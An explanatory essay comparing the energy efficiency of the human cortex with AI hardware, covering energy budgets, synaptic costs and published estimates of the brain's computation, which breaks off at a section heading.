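# The energy efficiency of the cortex and of computers, and how long computing efficiency can keep growing

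## The question and the quantities needed to answer it

The energy efficiency of computing is the amount of calculation a machine performs per unit of energy. It has grown roughly exponentially since the first electronic computers of the 1940s, a pattern engineers call Koomey's law. The usual benchmark is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Human thought depends heavily on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. From the comparison with the brain, some writers on artificial intelligence have concluded that machines will pass the human level before long, while others have put that more than a century away.

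### The argument and the claims inside it

The forecasting argument is that machines should in time think as well as people do on the same power, and then better. Computations per joule have grown exponentially for about eighty years, and the cortex shows that about 20 watts can support human thought. Hardware is approaching that efficiency, and no obvious barrier would stop it there.

The question involves three claims that each need their own evidence: one about how the energy efficiency of the cortex compares with that of today's hardware, one about how long computing efficiency will keep growing, and one about whether more efficiency brings more intelligence.

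Comparing the brain's energy efficiency with that of today's hardware depends on what counts as one operation in a brain, which nobody has settled. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) estimates that the brain is roughly 30 to 3,000 times as energy-efficient as AI hardware in real use, a lead of about 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude. The range is wide because published estimates of the brain's processing rate run from 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second.

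How long the growth lasts depends on physics and engineering. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, compared the brain's energy use with the minimum that physics allows for a calculation and concluded that no physical law forbids a mass-market device with the same computing power. Takahashi added that going far beyond the human level on conventional digital computers would take a great deal of energy. The online essay *Brain Efficiency* more directly challenges the idea that hardware can keep improving past the brain's level. It estimates that the brain's wiring is within about an order of magnitude of the energy limit for sending signals, given how that wiring is laid out. If so, a machine with the same layout could not improve on the brain by much, and further gains would have to come from a different design.

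The step from efficiency to intelligence is the weakest of the three. A more efficient chip runs the same program for less money but doesn't make the program more intelligent. It helps only indirectly, by letting developers afford to train and run larger systems. In *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) calls it a mistake to assume that a person and a machine need the same energy for the same mental task. A computer can sort a list of a thousand items in microseconds, for example, while a person takes about an hour. In Sandberg's view, the brain's energy use proves only that a system that efficient can exist, and other systems might do the same work with far less energy.

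Intelligence could also grow without any gain in chip efficiency, provided that someone paid for the extra electricity. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg argues that human intelligence is not the upper limit, partly because a data centre can draw 200 megawatts, ten million times the 20 watts a brain draws.

It helps to distinguish three quantities. Efficiency per operation is the number of elementary steps a system performs per joule. Efficiency per task is how much energy it needs to complete a piece of work, such as translating a page or fixing a bug. Capability is what the system can do, regardless of how much energy it uses. A pocket calculator, for example, uses less energy per multiplication than any person, but it can't write a letter.

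### Units

A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of energy use equal to one joule per second. A brain that runs on 20 watts therefore uses 20 joules every second, or about 1.7 million joules (0.48 kilowatt-hours) a day.

In an early essay on the brain as a computing machine, the neurophysiologist McCulloch calculated that the brain produces a quarter of a kilocalorie of heat per minute, but wrongly converted this to 2.4 watts. A quarter of a kilocalorie is about 1,050 joules, which over sixty seconds comes to about 17 watts. That is close to the modern figure and about seven times McCulloch's.

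The unit of work for a machine is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a binary version of scientific notation. Dividing operations per second (FLOP/s) by power in watts gives operations per joule (FLOP/J), because a watt is one joule per second. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, at up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt. That equals 1.4 trillion operations per joule, or about 0.7 trillionths of a joule per operation.

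The H100 figure is for 16-bit numbers. Precision, the number of bits a machine uses to store each number, has a large effect on the figure because shorter numbers need less circuitry to multiply and less energy to move. A 4-bit multiplication needs less circuitry than a 64-bit one, but both count as one FLOP.

Brains do not perform FLOPs, so anyone comparing them with computers has to choose what to count instead. A neuron, or nerve cell, signals by sending a spike, a brief electrical pulse, along its output fibre, the axon. The axon branches and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where an arriving spike makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is a synaptic event. Most estimates treat it as equivalent to one multiplication, since each synapse scales the signal by its own strength. Sandberg uses a figure of about 8,000 synapses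 per neuron, so counting synaptic events instead of spikes can make the estimate of a brain's computation about 8,000 times higher.

### Converting growth rates

Some sources give progress as a percentage per year and others as a doubling time. For steady growth at a yearly rate g, the conversion is

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

A quantity that grows 40% a year doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.4 = 0.693 / 0.336, or 2.06 years, so Epoch AI can describe the same trend as 40% a year or as a doubling every two years. Dividing 100 by 40 gives 2.5 years, which is too long because each year's gain builds on earlier gains.

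| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.8 years | 12.6 years | 6-fold |
| 26% | 3.0 years | 10.0 years | 10-fold |
| 40% | 2.1 years | 6.8 years | 29-fold |
| 60% | 1.5 years | 4.9 years | 110-fold |

Growth rates that look similar produce very different gains over time. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which uses a different sample of chips, finds that the energy efficiency of machine-learning processors doubles every 3.0 years. Over two decades, that gives a 100-fold gain, compared with more than 800-fold at 40% a year. Epoch AI's more recent *AI energy use* uses the faster rate of roughly 40% a year.

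At 40% growth a year, closing a gap of three orders of magnitude takes about 20 years. If an estimate of the brain's computation is wrong by a factor of ten, the predicted date at which hardware catches up is off by just under seven years. That error is serious for anyone planning a product but tolerable in a forecast that covers half a century, which is the main reason such rough estimates are worth making.

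### What the energy figure includes

Two further choices can change an efficiency figure severalfold for the same hardware. One is whether to use peak or sustained performance. The other is where to set the accounting boundary, meaning which energy to count as part of the computation.

A car's fuel efficiency depends on how the car is used and which energy is counted. An engine running at its best speed on a test bench may burn very little fuel for the work it does, but its mileage drops on a commute because it idles at traffic lights. The driver can count only the fuel that moves the car, or add the fuel burned by the air conditioning, or add the energy the refinery used to make the petrol. Each figure can be correct, but they measure different things, so comparing one car's bench result with another car's commute doesn't show which car is more efficient.

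A chip's peak performance is its rate when all its arithmetic circuits are busy on every clock cycle. Real programs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and the chip keeps drawing power while they wait. Sharma lists a peak of about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/J for Nvidia's B200 chip at 16 bits, but assumes 10^12 FLOP/J for real workloads.

The boundary can matter as much. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) gives two energy figures for the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant. With the full boundary, the prompt takes 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. The AI chips use 0.14 watt-hours of that, the ordinary processors and memory beside them use 0.06, and idle spare machines and the building's overhead, such as cooling, use about 0.02 each. A method with a narrower boundary gives 0.10 watt-hours. This is less than the AI chips'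 share of the full figure because the narrower method also uses a sample of busier machines, which are closer to peak conditions.

Estimates of the brain's energy efficiency also depend on whether they count the power used by the cortex, the whole brain or the whole body. The familiar figure of 20 watts is for the whole brain, though Sharma's table lists it for the cortex.

### Why a bare figure is useless

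Many published comparisons leave out the unit of work. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) compares the brain's 20 watts with the megawatts that large AI models draw in training, and describes an efficiency gap of many orders of magnitude. But a ratio of two powers doesn't measure relative efficiency, which also depends on how much work each system does. One training run yields a model that can serve millions of people, while a brain's years of learning serve one person.

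Even figures that state a ratio can be impossible to combine. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) puts the graphics processors of 2012 six to seven orders of magnitude behind the brain, while Sharma's estimate for 2026 is 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude. Together, these would imply that hardware gained about four orders of magnitude in fourteen years, but growth of 40% a year gives only two. The extra factor of a hundred most likely arises because the two sources count different things.

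The best-known case comes from the physicist Lawrence Krauss. In a 2015 passage that Sandberg quotes, he wrote that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, while the brain uses 10 watts. Closing that gap, a factor of 10^12, would take about 40 doublings of efficiency, or 120 years at three years per doubling. Krauss did not say how many operations per second he assumed, so Sandberg estimated the number from the power. At 25 billionths of a joule per operation, Sandberg's average for the computers then in use worldwide, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations per second, which is more than most estimates for the brain.

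Krauss's estimate of 120 years depends on unstated assumptions about how many operations per second the machine must perform and how much energy each one takes. Sharma and Takahashi both use 10^16 operations per second, and Sandberg gives 0.04 billionths of a joule per operation for a good graphics chip of the time. With these values, the machine needs 400 kilowatts. The gap shrinks to a factor of 40,000, or about 15 doublings, which would take 46 years at Krauss's pace.

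### Von Neumann's comparison

The mathematician John von Neumann probably made the first worked comparison, using as its unit one switching action by a neuron or an electronic part. In a September 1948 lecture, *The general and logical theory of automata*, he estimated that a vacuum tube, the switch used in computers at the time, dissipated about a billion times more energy than a neuron. The tube also switched about 2,000 times faster, allowing for the fact that tubes in a computer rarely work at full duty, so it was about a million times less efficient overall. *The Computer and the Brain*, published unfinished in 1958 after his death, repeated the comparison with new figures. It divided the brain's 10 watts among 10^10 neurons to get a billionth of a watt each, against 5 to 10 watts for a tube and as little as a tenth of a watt for the new transistor. Neurons used 10^8 to 10^9 times less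 power but were 10^4 to 10^5 times slower, which made them about 10^4 times more efficient. The method is still standard, but its weak point is the unit, which treats a whole neuron, with its thousands of synapses, as a single switch.

### The steps of the estimate

A modern version has more to measure, and the order matters because each result feeds the next.

1. Measure the energy that the cortex uses, as distinct from the brain or the body.
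2. Estimate how much the cortex computes with it, in synaptic events or another stated unit.
3. Measure what current AI hardware achieves per joule, at a stated precision and boundary, under real loads as well as at peak.
4. Compare the two, operation by operation.
5. Compare them again by the energy each needs for a finished piece of work.
6. Measure how fast the efficiency of hardware improves.
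7. Find the ceiling for conventional chips, which the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit can release, helps to set.
8. Judge the kinds of hardware that might pass that ceiling.
9. Project the trend beyond parity, the point at which hardware matches the cortex on a stated measure, and work out what it implies for capability.

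## Measuring the energy the cortex uses

The cortex takes about 9 of the brain's 20 watts, and roughly half of that turns to heat before neurons can use it. Anyone comparing the cortex with a computer needs these smaller figures and needs to know what the cortex uses the energy for.

### From glucose to watts

The brain runs almost entirely on glucose, so physiologists can find how much power it uses by measuring how much glucose it takes up. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) cites a median of 77 milligrams a minute for young adults. Burning a milligram of glucose releases about 15.6 joules, so this supplies about 1,200 joules a minute, or 20 watts.

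Lennie started from brain scans showing that a gram of resting human cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose a minute. The cortex has an area of 190,000 square millimetres and is 2.5 millimetres thick, so it weighs about 475 grams. It therefore uses 190 micromoles, or 34 milligrams, of glucose a minute. That is about 9 watts, or 44% of the brain's total.

Cells break down glucose and use part of its energy to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work. The rest of the energy becomes heat. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) assumes that each glucose molecule yields 32 ATP molecules and that each ATP provides 6.4 × 10^-20 joules. With those values, ATP supplies 9.6 watts to the brain as a whole and 4.4 watts to the cortex. The energy in one ATP depends on conditions in the cell, and Sandberg uses a rounder 10^-19 joules. With an intermediate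 value of 8.6 × 10^-20 joules, about 20 times the thermal energy kT at body temperature, Lennie's count of 5.7 × 10^19 ATP molecules a second for the cortex comes to 4.9 watts.

The 9-watt figure includes the energy lost in turning fuel into ATP, much as a computer's power draw at the wall socket includes the losses in its power supply. The figure of 4 to 5 watts excludes those losses, so it is closer to the power that reaches a chip. Comparing the whole brain's 20 watts with the power of a bare chip overstates the cortex's energy use about fourfold.

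These figures describe a brain at rest, but a demanding task adds only about 5% to the brain's energy use, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). The energy use of single regions varies more. Lennie cites scans in which the visual cortex used about 50% more glucose when people went from darkness to a rich, flickering scene. Since the brain's total energy use stays almost fixed, he infers that the brain has to shift energy between regions as tasks change.

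### Building an energy budget

Glucose measurements give the cortex's total energy use but don't show what the energy is used for. To find out, neuroscientists build an energy budget by counting the ions that cross a neuron's membrane, converting that count into the ATP needed to pump them back, and multiplying by firing rates and cell numbers. Then they check the sum against measured glucose use.

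A resting neuron keeps a voltage across its membrane by holding sodium ions outside. During a spike, channels open and sodium rushes in, which briefly reverses the voltage. Pumps then push the sodium out again, at a cost of one ATP for every three ions, so the price of a spike depends on how much sodium got in. The least that could produce the voltage change is

sodium ions = membrane area × capacitance per unit area × voltage change / charge of one ion

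Lennie's average human neuron has 100 millimetres of axon within the cortex. The axon is 0.3 micrometres thick, so its membrane has an area of about 94,000 square micrometres. With textbook values of one microfarad per square centimetre for the capacitance and a tenth of a volt for the voltage change, about 6,200 ions must cross each square micrometre of membrane, or about 590 million for the whole axon.

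Real spikes let in more sodium than this minimum, because potassium ions start to flow out before the sodium has finished flowing in, and extra sodium has to enter to offset them. Early budgets therefore multiplied the minimum by four. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) traces that factor to an estimate for the giant axon of the squid. For the human axon, that factor gives about 2.4 billion sodium ions, or 780 million ATP, per spike.

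A spike that reaches a synapse may release a vesicle, a packet of chemical transmitter. The transmitter opens channels that let sodium into the receiving neuron, which then uses energy to pump it out. *Brain Energetics, Mitochondria, and Traumatic Brain Injury* (2019) estimates that transmission uses about 164,000 ATP molecules per vesicle, or 1.4 × 10^-14 joules, with roughly 85% of that energy used on the receiving side. Many spikes release no vesicle. Lennie assumes that half fail to, which lowers the average to about 7 × 10^-15 joules per arriving spike.

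Cells use the rest of the energy budget whether or not they signal. Sodium constantly leaks into neurons, so their pumps must keep working to maintain the resting voltage. Cells also use energy for housekeeping, such as replacing worn-out parts.

### Why synapses overtook spikes

In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) estimated how much energy different parts of signalling use in rodent grey matter, the tissue that holds the cell bodies and most of the synapses. Assuming that neurons fire four times a second on average, they calculated that spikes use 47% of signalling energy and the currents in receiving neurons use 34%.

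Howarth and colleagues repeated the calculation after recordings had shown that estimates from the squid did not apply well to mammalian neurons. In the main type of cortical neuron, the sodium and potassium currents hardly overlap, and a spike lets in only 1.24 times the minimum amount of sodium. Replacing 4 with 1.24 changed the budget as follows, in micromoles of ATP per gram of cortex per minute.

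| Process in rat cortex | Share, 2001 | Share, 2012 | Amount, 2001 | Amount, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 21% | 14.1 | 4.3 |
| Currents in receiving neurons | 34% | 50% | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Resting voltage | 13% | 20% | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Transmitter release and recycling | 6% | 9% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| All signalling | 100% | 100% | 30.0 | 20.4 |

In the new budget, synapses use as much ATP as before, but their share of the total is larger because spikes use about 70% less.

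Other evidence suggests that synapses use more energy than either budget allows. Karbowski (2014), in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, argues that the early calculations set the probability of transmitter release too low, and notes that a correction by Harris and colleagues also made synapses the largest use of energy. A model in Karbowski (2012), *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains*, gives a release probability of 0.45 for the rat's visual cortex, whereas the 2001 budget assumed 0.25. The review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* adds that the budgets may understate the energy needed to recycle vesicles, because nerve endings become much worse at recycling them as soon as experimenters block their ATP supply.

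The revised signalling budget accounts for only 20.4 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, but measured use in rat cortex is 33 to 50, depending on the region. If the budget is right, housekeeping must use between 38% and 59% of the total. Howarth and colleagues call housekeeping the most likely reason for the mismatch, and cite estimates that it uses 25% to 50%. Karbowski cites a ratio in which signalling uses about four times as much energy as everything else, which would leave only 20% for housekeeping.

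In *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) blocked one housekeeping process at a time in slices of young rat brain and measured how far oxygen use fell. Rebuilding the two kinds of filament in the cell's internal skeleton accounted for 25% and 22% of oxygen use, and making fats for another 18%, while making proteins accounted for little. A slice in a dish does much less signalling than an awake brain, so these shares would be smaller in a living animal. The results still show that housekeeping uses enough energy to account for much of the gap.

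### The human cortex and its low firing rate

Human cortical neurons are larger than a rat's and form more synapses, so each spike uses more energy. Lennie scaled the 2001 rat budget up to a human neuron with 17,500 synapses and got 2.4 × 10^9 ATP per spike, or about 2 × 10^-10 joules, which is 3.3 times the rat figure. Currents in the receiving neurons use 52% of this energy, and sending the spike along the axon uses 33%. Synapses were therefore already the largest use of energy in this budget, even though it assumed, based on squid axons, that sending a spike takes four times the theoretical minimum energy.

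Published estimates of the energy used per spike differ partly because some cover only the spike itself. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives about 1.2 × 10^8 ATP per spike for a rodent neuron, excluding the energy used at synapses. That is a twentieth of Lennie's figure, which already includes synaptic energy, so adding that energy to his figure would count it twice.

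From the cost per spike, Lennie worked out how often human neurons can afford to fire:

1. The cortex makes 3.4 × 10^21 ATP a minute.
2. Experiments with drugs that stop the sodium pumps show that pumping takes about half, or 1.7 × 10^21.
3. Resting voltages in neurons and their supporting cells use 1.3 × 10^21 of that, which leaves about 3.9 × 10^20 for spikes and their effects.
4. Pumping back the ions moved by one spike takes 2.2 × 10^9 ATP. Shared among 19 billion neurons, the remainder pays for 0.16 spikes per second each, or one spike every six seconds.

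The result is uncertain because the energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers. An error of 10% in the energy used to maintain resting voltages would change that remainder by about a third. When Lennie tried a set of assumptions that all lower the energy used per spike, the rate rose to 0.94 per second. Replacing the squid's factor with 1.24 raises the rate less, to about 0.22 per second, by lowering the energy used per spike to about 1.8 × 10^9 ATP. Karbowski's 2012 model, fitted to several mammals, gives average rates of around one per second, with somewhat lower rates in larger brains.

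An average of about 0.2 to 1 spike per second is therefore plausible for human cortex, while the figure of four per second in the rat budgets is implausibly high. On Lennie's best estimates, a cortex averaging 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Even on the generous assumptions, it would exceed that amount at 3.1 spikes per second.

The limit applies to the average firing rate, and single neurons can fire much faster for a short time. If a strong signal means ten spikes in a fifth of a second, the cortex has enough energy for about one neuron in 312 to send one at any moment, provided the others stay silent. Estimates of how much the cortex computes depend directly on this average rate.

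### The cost of a synapse

A simpler way to divide up the energy is to calculate how much glucose a piece of cortex uses per synapse. Karbowski did this in the 2012 paper with published data from rats, cats, monkeys and humans of different ages. In primates, each synapse accounts for 5,000 to 9,000 glucose molecules a second, or 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules.

Within a given species and region, energy use per synapse showed no significant trend from birth to adulthood, but it was not strictly constant. In the cat's visual cortex, synapse density rose about 18-fold during development while glucose use rose only about fourfold, so energy use per synapse must have changed considerably. In two regions of the human cortex, it was two to three times above its usual level between early childhood and the mid-teens.

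The per-synapse figure is the tissue's entire energy use divided by its number of synapses, so it includes the energy used for spikes, resting voltages and housekeeping. It happens to be close to the 164,000 ATP needed to release one vesicle, but it measures energy use per second rather than per release. At Lennie's firing and failure rates, a synapse releases a vesicle only about once every twelve seconds, so vesicle release accounts for only a small part of the figure.

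The cost per synapse allows a quick check on the power of the cortex. At 8.6 × 10^-20 joules per ATP, each synapse accounts for 1.4 to 2.4 × 10^-14 watts. Estimates of the number of synapses are often no more precise than 10^14 to 10^15, which gives

10^14 × 1.4 × 10^-14 W = 1.4 W

10^15 × 2.4 × 10^-14 W = 24 W

Most of that spread comes from the synapse count. At measured densities of 5 to 7 × 10^8 synapses per cubic millimetre, a cortex of 475,000 cubic millimetres has between 2.4 and 3.3 × 10^14 synapses. That narrows the power to between 3.3 and 8 watts, a range that includes the 4.9 watts from Lennie's ATP count. The comparison would reveal a tenfold error somewhere in the calculation, but it can't independently confirm the total, because Karbowski's figure for energy use per synapse itself comes from glucose measurements.

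### What stays constant across mammals

Much of the detailed evidence comes from rats, but the density of synapses carries over to humans. Karbowski's 2014 review gives a density of about 5 × 10^11 per cubic centimetre in adult mammals of all sizes, and 80 to 90% of those synapses are excitatory, meaning that they make the next neuron more likely to fire.

Energy use per neuron is also roughly constant across species. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, combined glucose measurements with neuron counts for three rodents and three primates, including humans. Brain mass varied more than 3,600-fold, but glucose use per neuron varied only 1.4-fold. On this evidence, the human brain takes 20% of the body's energy simply because it has so many neurons. The 1.4-fold range is for the whole brain, and estimates for the cortex alone vary more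 widely. A neuron in the cortex uses nearly 20 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and holds about 80% of its neurons.

Larger brains use less energy per gram, so a brain with 100 times the volume uses only about 50 times the energy. Karbowski calculates that a cubic millimetre of human visual cortex uses about a quarter of the energy of the same volume in a mouse. Since synapses are equally dense in both, each human synapse must use less energy too. This is consistent with the 2012 data, in which synapses in the visual cortex of rats and cats used about five times as much energy as those of primates. Firing rates are also lower in larger brains, as they must be if a human neuron uses the same total energy as a rat neuron but three times as much for each spike.

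Using a rat figure for the human cortex can therefore more than double an estimate. *Brain Energetics, Mitochondria, and Traumatic Brain Injury* says that human cortex needs 3 × 10^23 ATP per second per cubic metre. That equals 30 micromoles per gram per minute, the same as the signalling total in the 2001 rat budget, while Lennie's rate for humans is 12 micromoles. At the higher rate, a human cortex would need about 12 watts of ATP instead of 4.9.

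### How much of the energy pays for computation

The budgets so far divide energy by cellular process, but Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divided it by purpose. They treat each neuron as making an estimate from its inputs and sending the answer in the timing of its spikes. The energy for computation is the ATP needed to restore the ion balance after the input currents that lead up to a spike. The energy for communication includes what is needed to produce the spikes, maintain the resting voltage of the axons and recycle vesicles.

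On this definition, computation uses very little energy. A preprint of the work, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts of ATP for computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts for communication, out of the 20 watts the brain takes in as glucose. Another 27% of the cortex's power goes to growing and maintaining synapses, which a chip running an already trained AI model doesn't have to do.

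Tonielli, Lupo and colleagues (2026), who simulate sleep in *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency*, use 3.09 watts of ATP for the cortex's grey matter and 1.85 watts for its white matter, the long-distance wiring underneath. Subtracting 27% from the total of 4.94 watts leaves 3.6 watts, which matches the sum of computation and communication and makes that sum plausible. Their grey-matter figure is well below Lennie's 4.9 watts, so even the basic power of the cortex is uncertain by perhaps a factor of 1.5.

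The 0.1 watts seems to contradict the finding that half of signalling energy goes on currents in receiving neurons, which are much the same thing as computation in Levy and Calvert's sense. Most of the conflict disappears once firing rates are taken into account. The 50% is for a rat cortex in which neurons fire four times a second, and these currents cost nothing when no spikes arrive. At Lennie's human rate of 0.16 spikes per second, they come to

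0.16 × 1.2 × 10^9 ATP × 1.9 × 10^10 neurons × 8.6 × 10^-20 J = 0.3 W

That is still three times the published figure. An earlier version of the study, Levy and Calvert's *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at just over 20 times as much. It is fair to say that computation uses a few tenths of a watt or less, but the exact ratio of 35 between communication and computation deserves little weight.

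Small as this amount is, Levy and Calvert calculate that a neuron's computation uses about 10^8 times more energy per bit than the theoretical minimum, which bears on how much computers can improve. They also argue that the energy needed for communication helps explain how neurons are designed. In their model, a neuron gets the most information per joule when about 2,000 synaptic inputs go into each spike, close to a separate estimate of 2,500. The model gives this result only when it includes the energy used for both computation and communication.

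In *Brain power* (2021), a commentary published with the study, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian welcomed the new accounting but advised later researchers to examine its assumptions about what counts as computation and about the constraints that living cells impose. He describes communication as moving information without changing it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain, and computation as turning an input into a different output. The two are harder to separate inside the cortex, where Balasubramanian lists the effects of spikes on receiving neurons among the energy-intensive processes that count as communication, while Levy and Calvert count the energy used by the input currents as computation.

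The figure of 0.1 watts depends heavily on what counts as computation. A neuron needs a resting voltage to compute or communicate, and Lennie estimates that maintaining these voltages takes 28% of the cortex's energy, or about 1.4 watts. Counting even a quarter of that as computation would more than quadruple the 0.1 watts. A working chip also uses power to move data and keep circuits ready, so the fair comparison is with the cortex's total power use, which is 4 to 5 watts of ATP or about 9 watts of glucose.

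## Estimating how much computation the cortex does

The amount of computation the cortex does is far less certain than its power consumption, which physiologists know to within a factor of about two. The forecasting group AI Impacts (2015) found published estimates for the whole brain ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s.

### Why there is no agreed figure

Estimates differ mostly because scientists disagree about what to count. A chip has a definite number of FLOP/s because engineers built it from circuits that add and multiply numbers, but a neuron has no such circuits. A scientist can describe a neuron as a switch, a sum of weighted inputs, a set of equations for ion currents or a collection of moving molecules, and each description leads to a different number of operations.

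In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a roadmap for simulating whole brains, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They estimated that simulating one brain would need 10^15 FLOP/s with a model of averaged groups of neurons, 10^22 with a model of the electrical state of every short stretch of nerve fibre, and 10^43 with a model that follows single molecules.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, avoided this problem by asking instead how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a brain can do, given the right software. He compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only example is made of steel. An engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough to replace the steel, but a better design might need fewer. His estimates therefore describe how much computing power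 would be enough for a computer, and do not measure what happens inside a brain. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts.

### Counting what neurons do

The most common approach, which Carlsmith calls the mechanistic method, starts from synaptic events:

operations per second = synapses × spikes per second × operations per synaptic event

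Carlsmith assumes that the whole brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and that neurons fire an average of 0.1 to 1 times per second. Multiplying these ranges gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. The firing rate is based mainly on Lennie's energy budget. Electrode recordings often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent.

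The simplest assumption is that each event takes one FLOP. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so a simulation only needs to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, without multiplying anything. The addition doesn't need high precision. Bartol and colleagues estimated that a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough.

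A real synapse is more complicated, because its effect on the next cell rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOPs to calculate this rise and fall. Carlsmith uses an upper figure of 100 FLOPs per event to leave room for other complications, which gives him a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times more synapses than neurons, but a simulation may have to check every neuron a thousand times a second, while an average synapse receives at most one spike a second. The number of neuron checks may therefore be roughly the same as the number of spikes arriving at synapses. How much computation each check takes depends on the model of the neuron. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe the ion currents behind a spike. A simplified model by Eugene Izhikevich reproduces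 about as many known firing patterns with roughly a hundredth of the computation.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model | 13,000 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| Seven-layer artificial neural network | 20 billion | 2 × 10^21 |

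Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley equations are already more than the job requires, and takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for firing as well.

The last row of the table comes from an experiment on dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives its inputs. Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, and needed seven layers to do it accurately. When they removed the currents through one type of receptor from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. If predicting each neuron takes the seven-layer network, the estimate of the brain's total computation rises by four orders of magnitude. Carlsmith calls the result suggestive but gives it little weight, partly because a smaller network might do as well. Predicting a system can also take far more computation than the system performs,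 as when forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane.

In a blog post, the AI researcher Dettmers makes a stronger case for dendrites. Branches of a dendrite can produce their own small spikes, and he thinks this makes one neuron about as complex as an artificial network with two convolutional layers, the kind used to recognise images. He estimates that the whole brain performs about 10^21 FLOP/s. But he attributes almost all of this computation to the cerebellum, so the figure is of little use for estimating the cortex's computation, even if it is right.

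One argument, which Carlsmith credits to Dario Amodei, limits how much computation dendrites can add. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one threshold. At one FLOP per addition and ten for the threshold, this takes 1,010 FLOPs. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply their own threshold before the cell body combines the results, the total is only 1,120. A branching tree can't have more of these branches than inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold. But the argument assumes that the simulation updates both models equally often. If synapses need updating only when a spike arrives but branches need it every millisecond, 100 branches per neuron could raise the total a hundredfold.

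Learning and slower chemical signals probably add less. A simple rule for strengthening or weakening a synapse takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update, and the standard method for training AI models roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event for learning, which leaves his range unchanged. He expects little extra from hormone-like signals such as oxytocin, which spread slowly, act on whole groups of cells and are released by a cell only once every few seconds. He also expects little from glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Sharma disagrees, and counts chemical signals and glia among the processes that raise estimates by orders of magnitude.

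### Scaling up from the retina

Another method is to estimate the computation needed for one part of the brain whose work engineers know how to reproduce, then scale up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec chose the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye that first processes an image. He estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with 10^9 calculations per second, based on how much computation similar steps take in computer vision. He then multiplied by 100,000 to account for the rest of the brain, which gave 10^14 calculations per second. A similar calculation by Ralph Merkle gave 10^12 to 10^14.

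This method avoids having to decide which details of a neuron matter, because the computer only has to produce the same output. But nobody knows whether the programs do everything the retina does. Carlsmith notes that recent neural-network models of the retina's output cells need at least about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. With a million such cells, one retina would need 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying by the same 100,000 would put the brain at 10^18 FLOP/s instead of 10^14.

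The scaling step is just as doubtful. Signals in the retina flow almost entirely in one direction, whereas the cortex is full of feedback, and some important kinds of dendritic computation don't occur in the retina.

Comparisons with other parts of the brain give similar totals. Ray Kurzweil got 10^14 calculations per second from a model of how people locate sounds and 10^15 from a simulation of part of the cerebellum. Eric Drexler compared several AI systems with the brain functions they resemble and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough. Carlsmith gives all such estimates less weight than the count of synaptic events. He treats the estimates based on the visual cortex as weak evidence that the range of 10^13 to 10^17 isn't much too low.

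### An upper bound from energy

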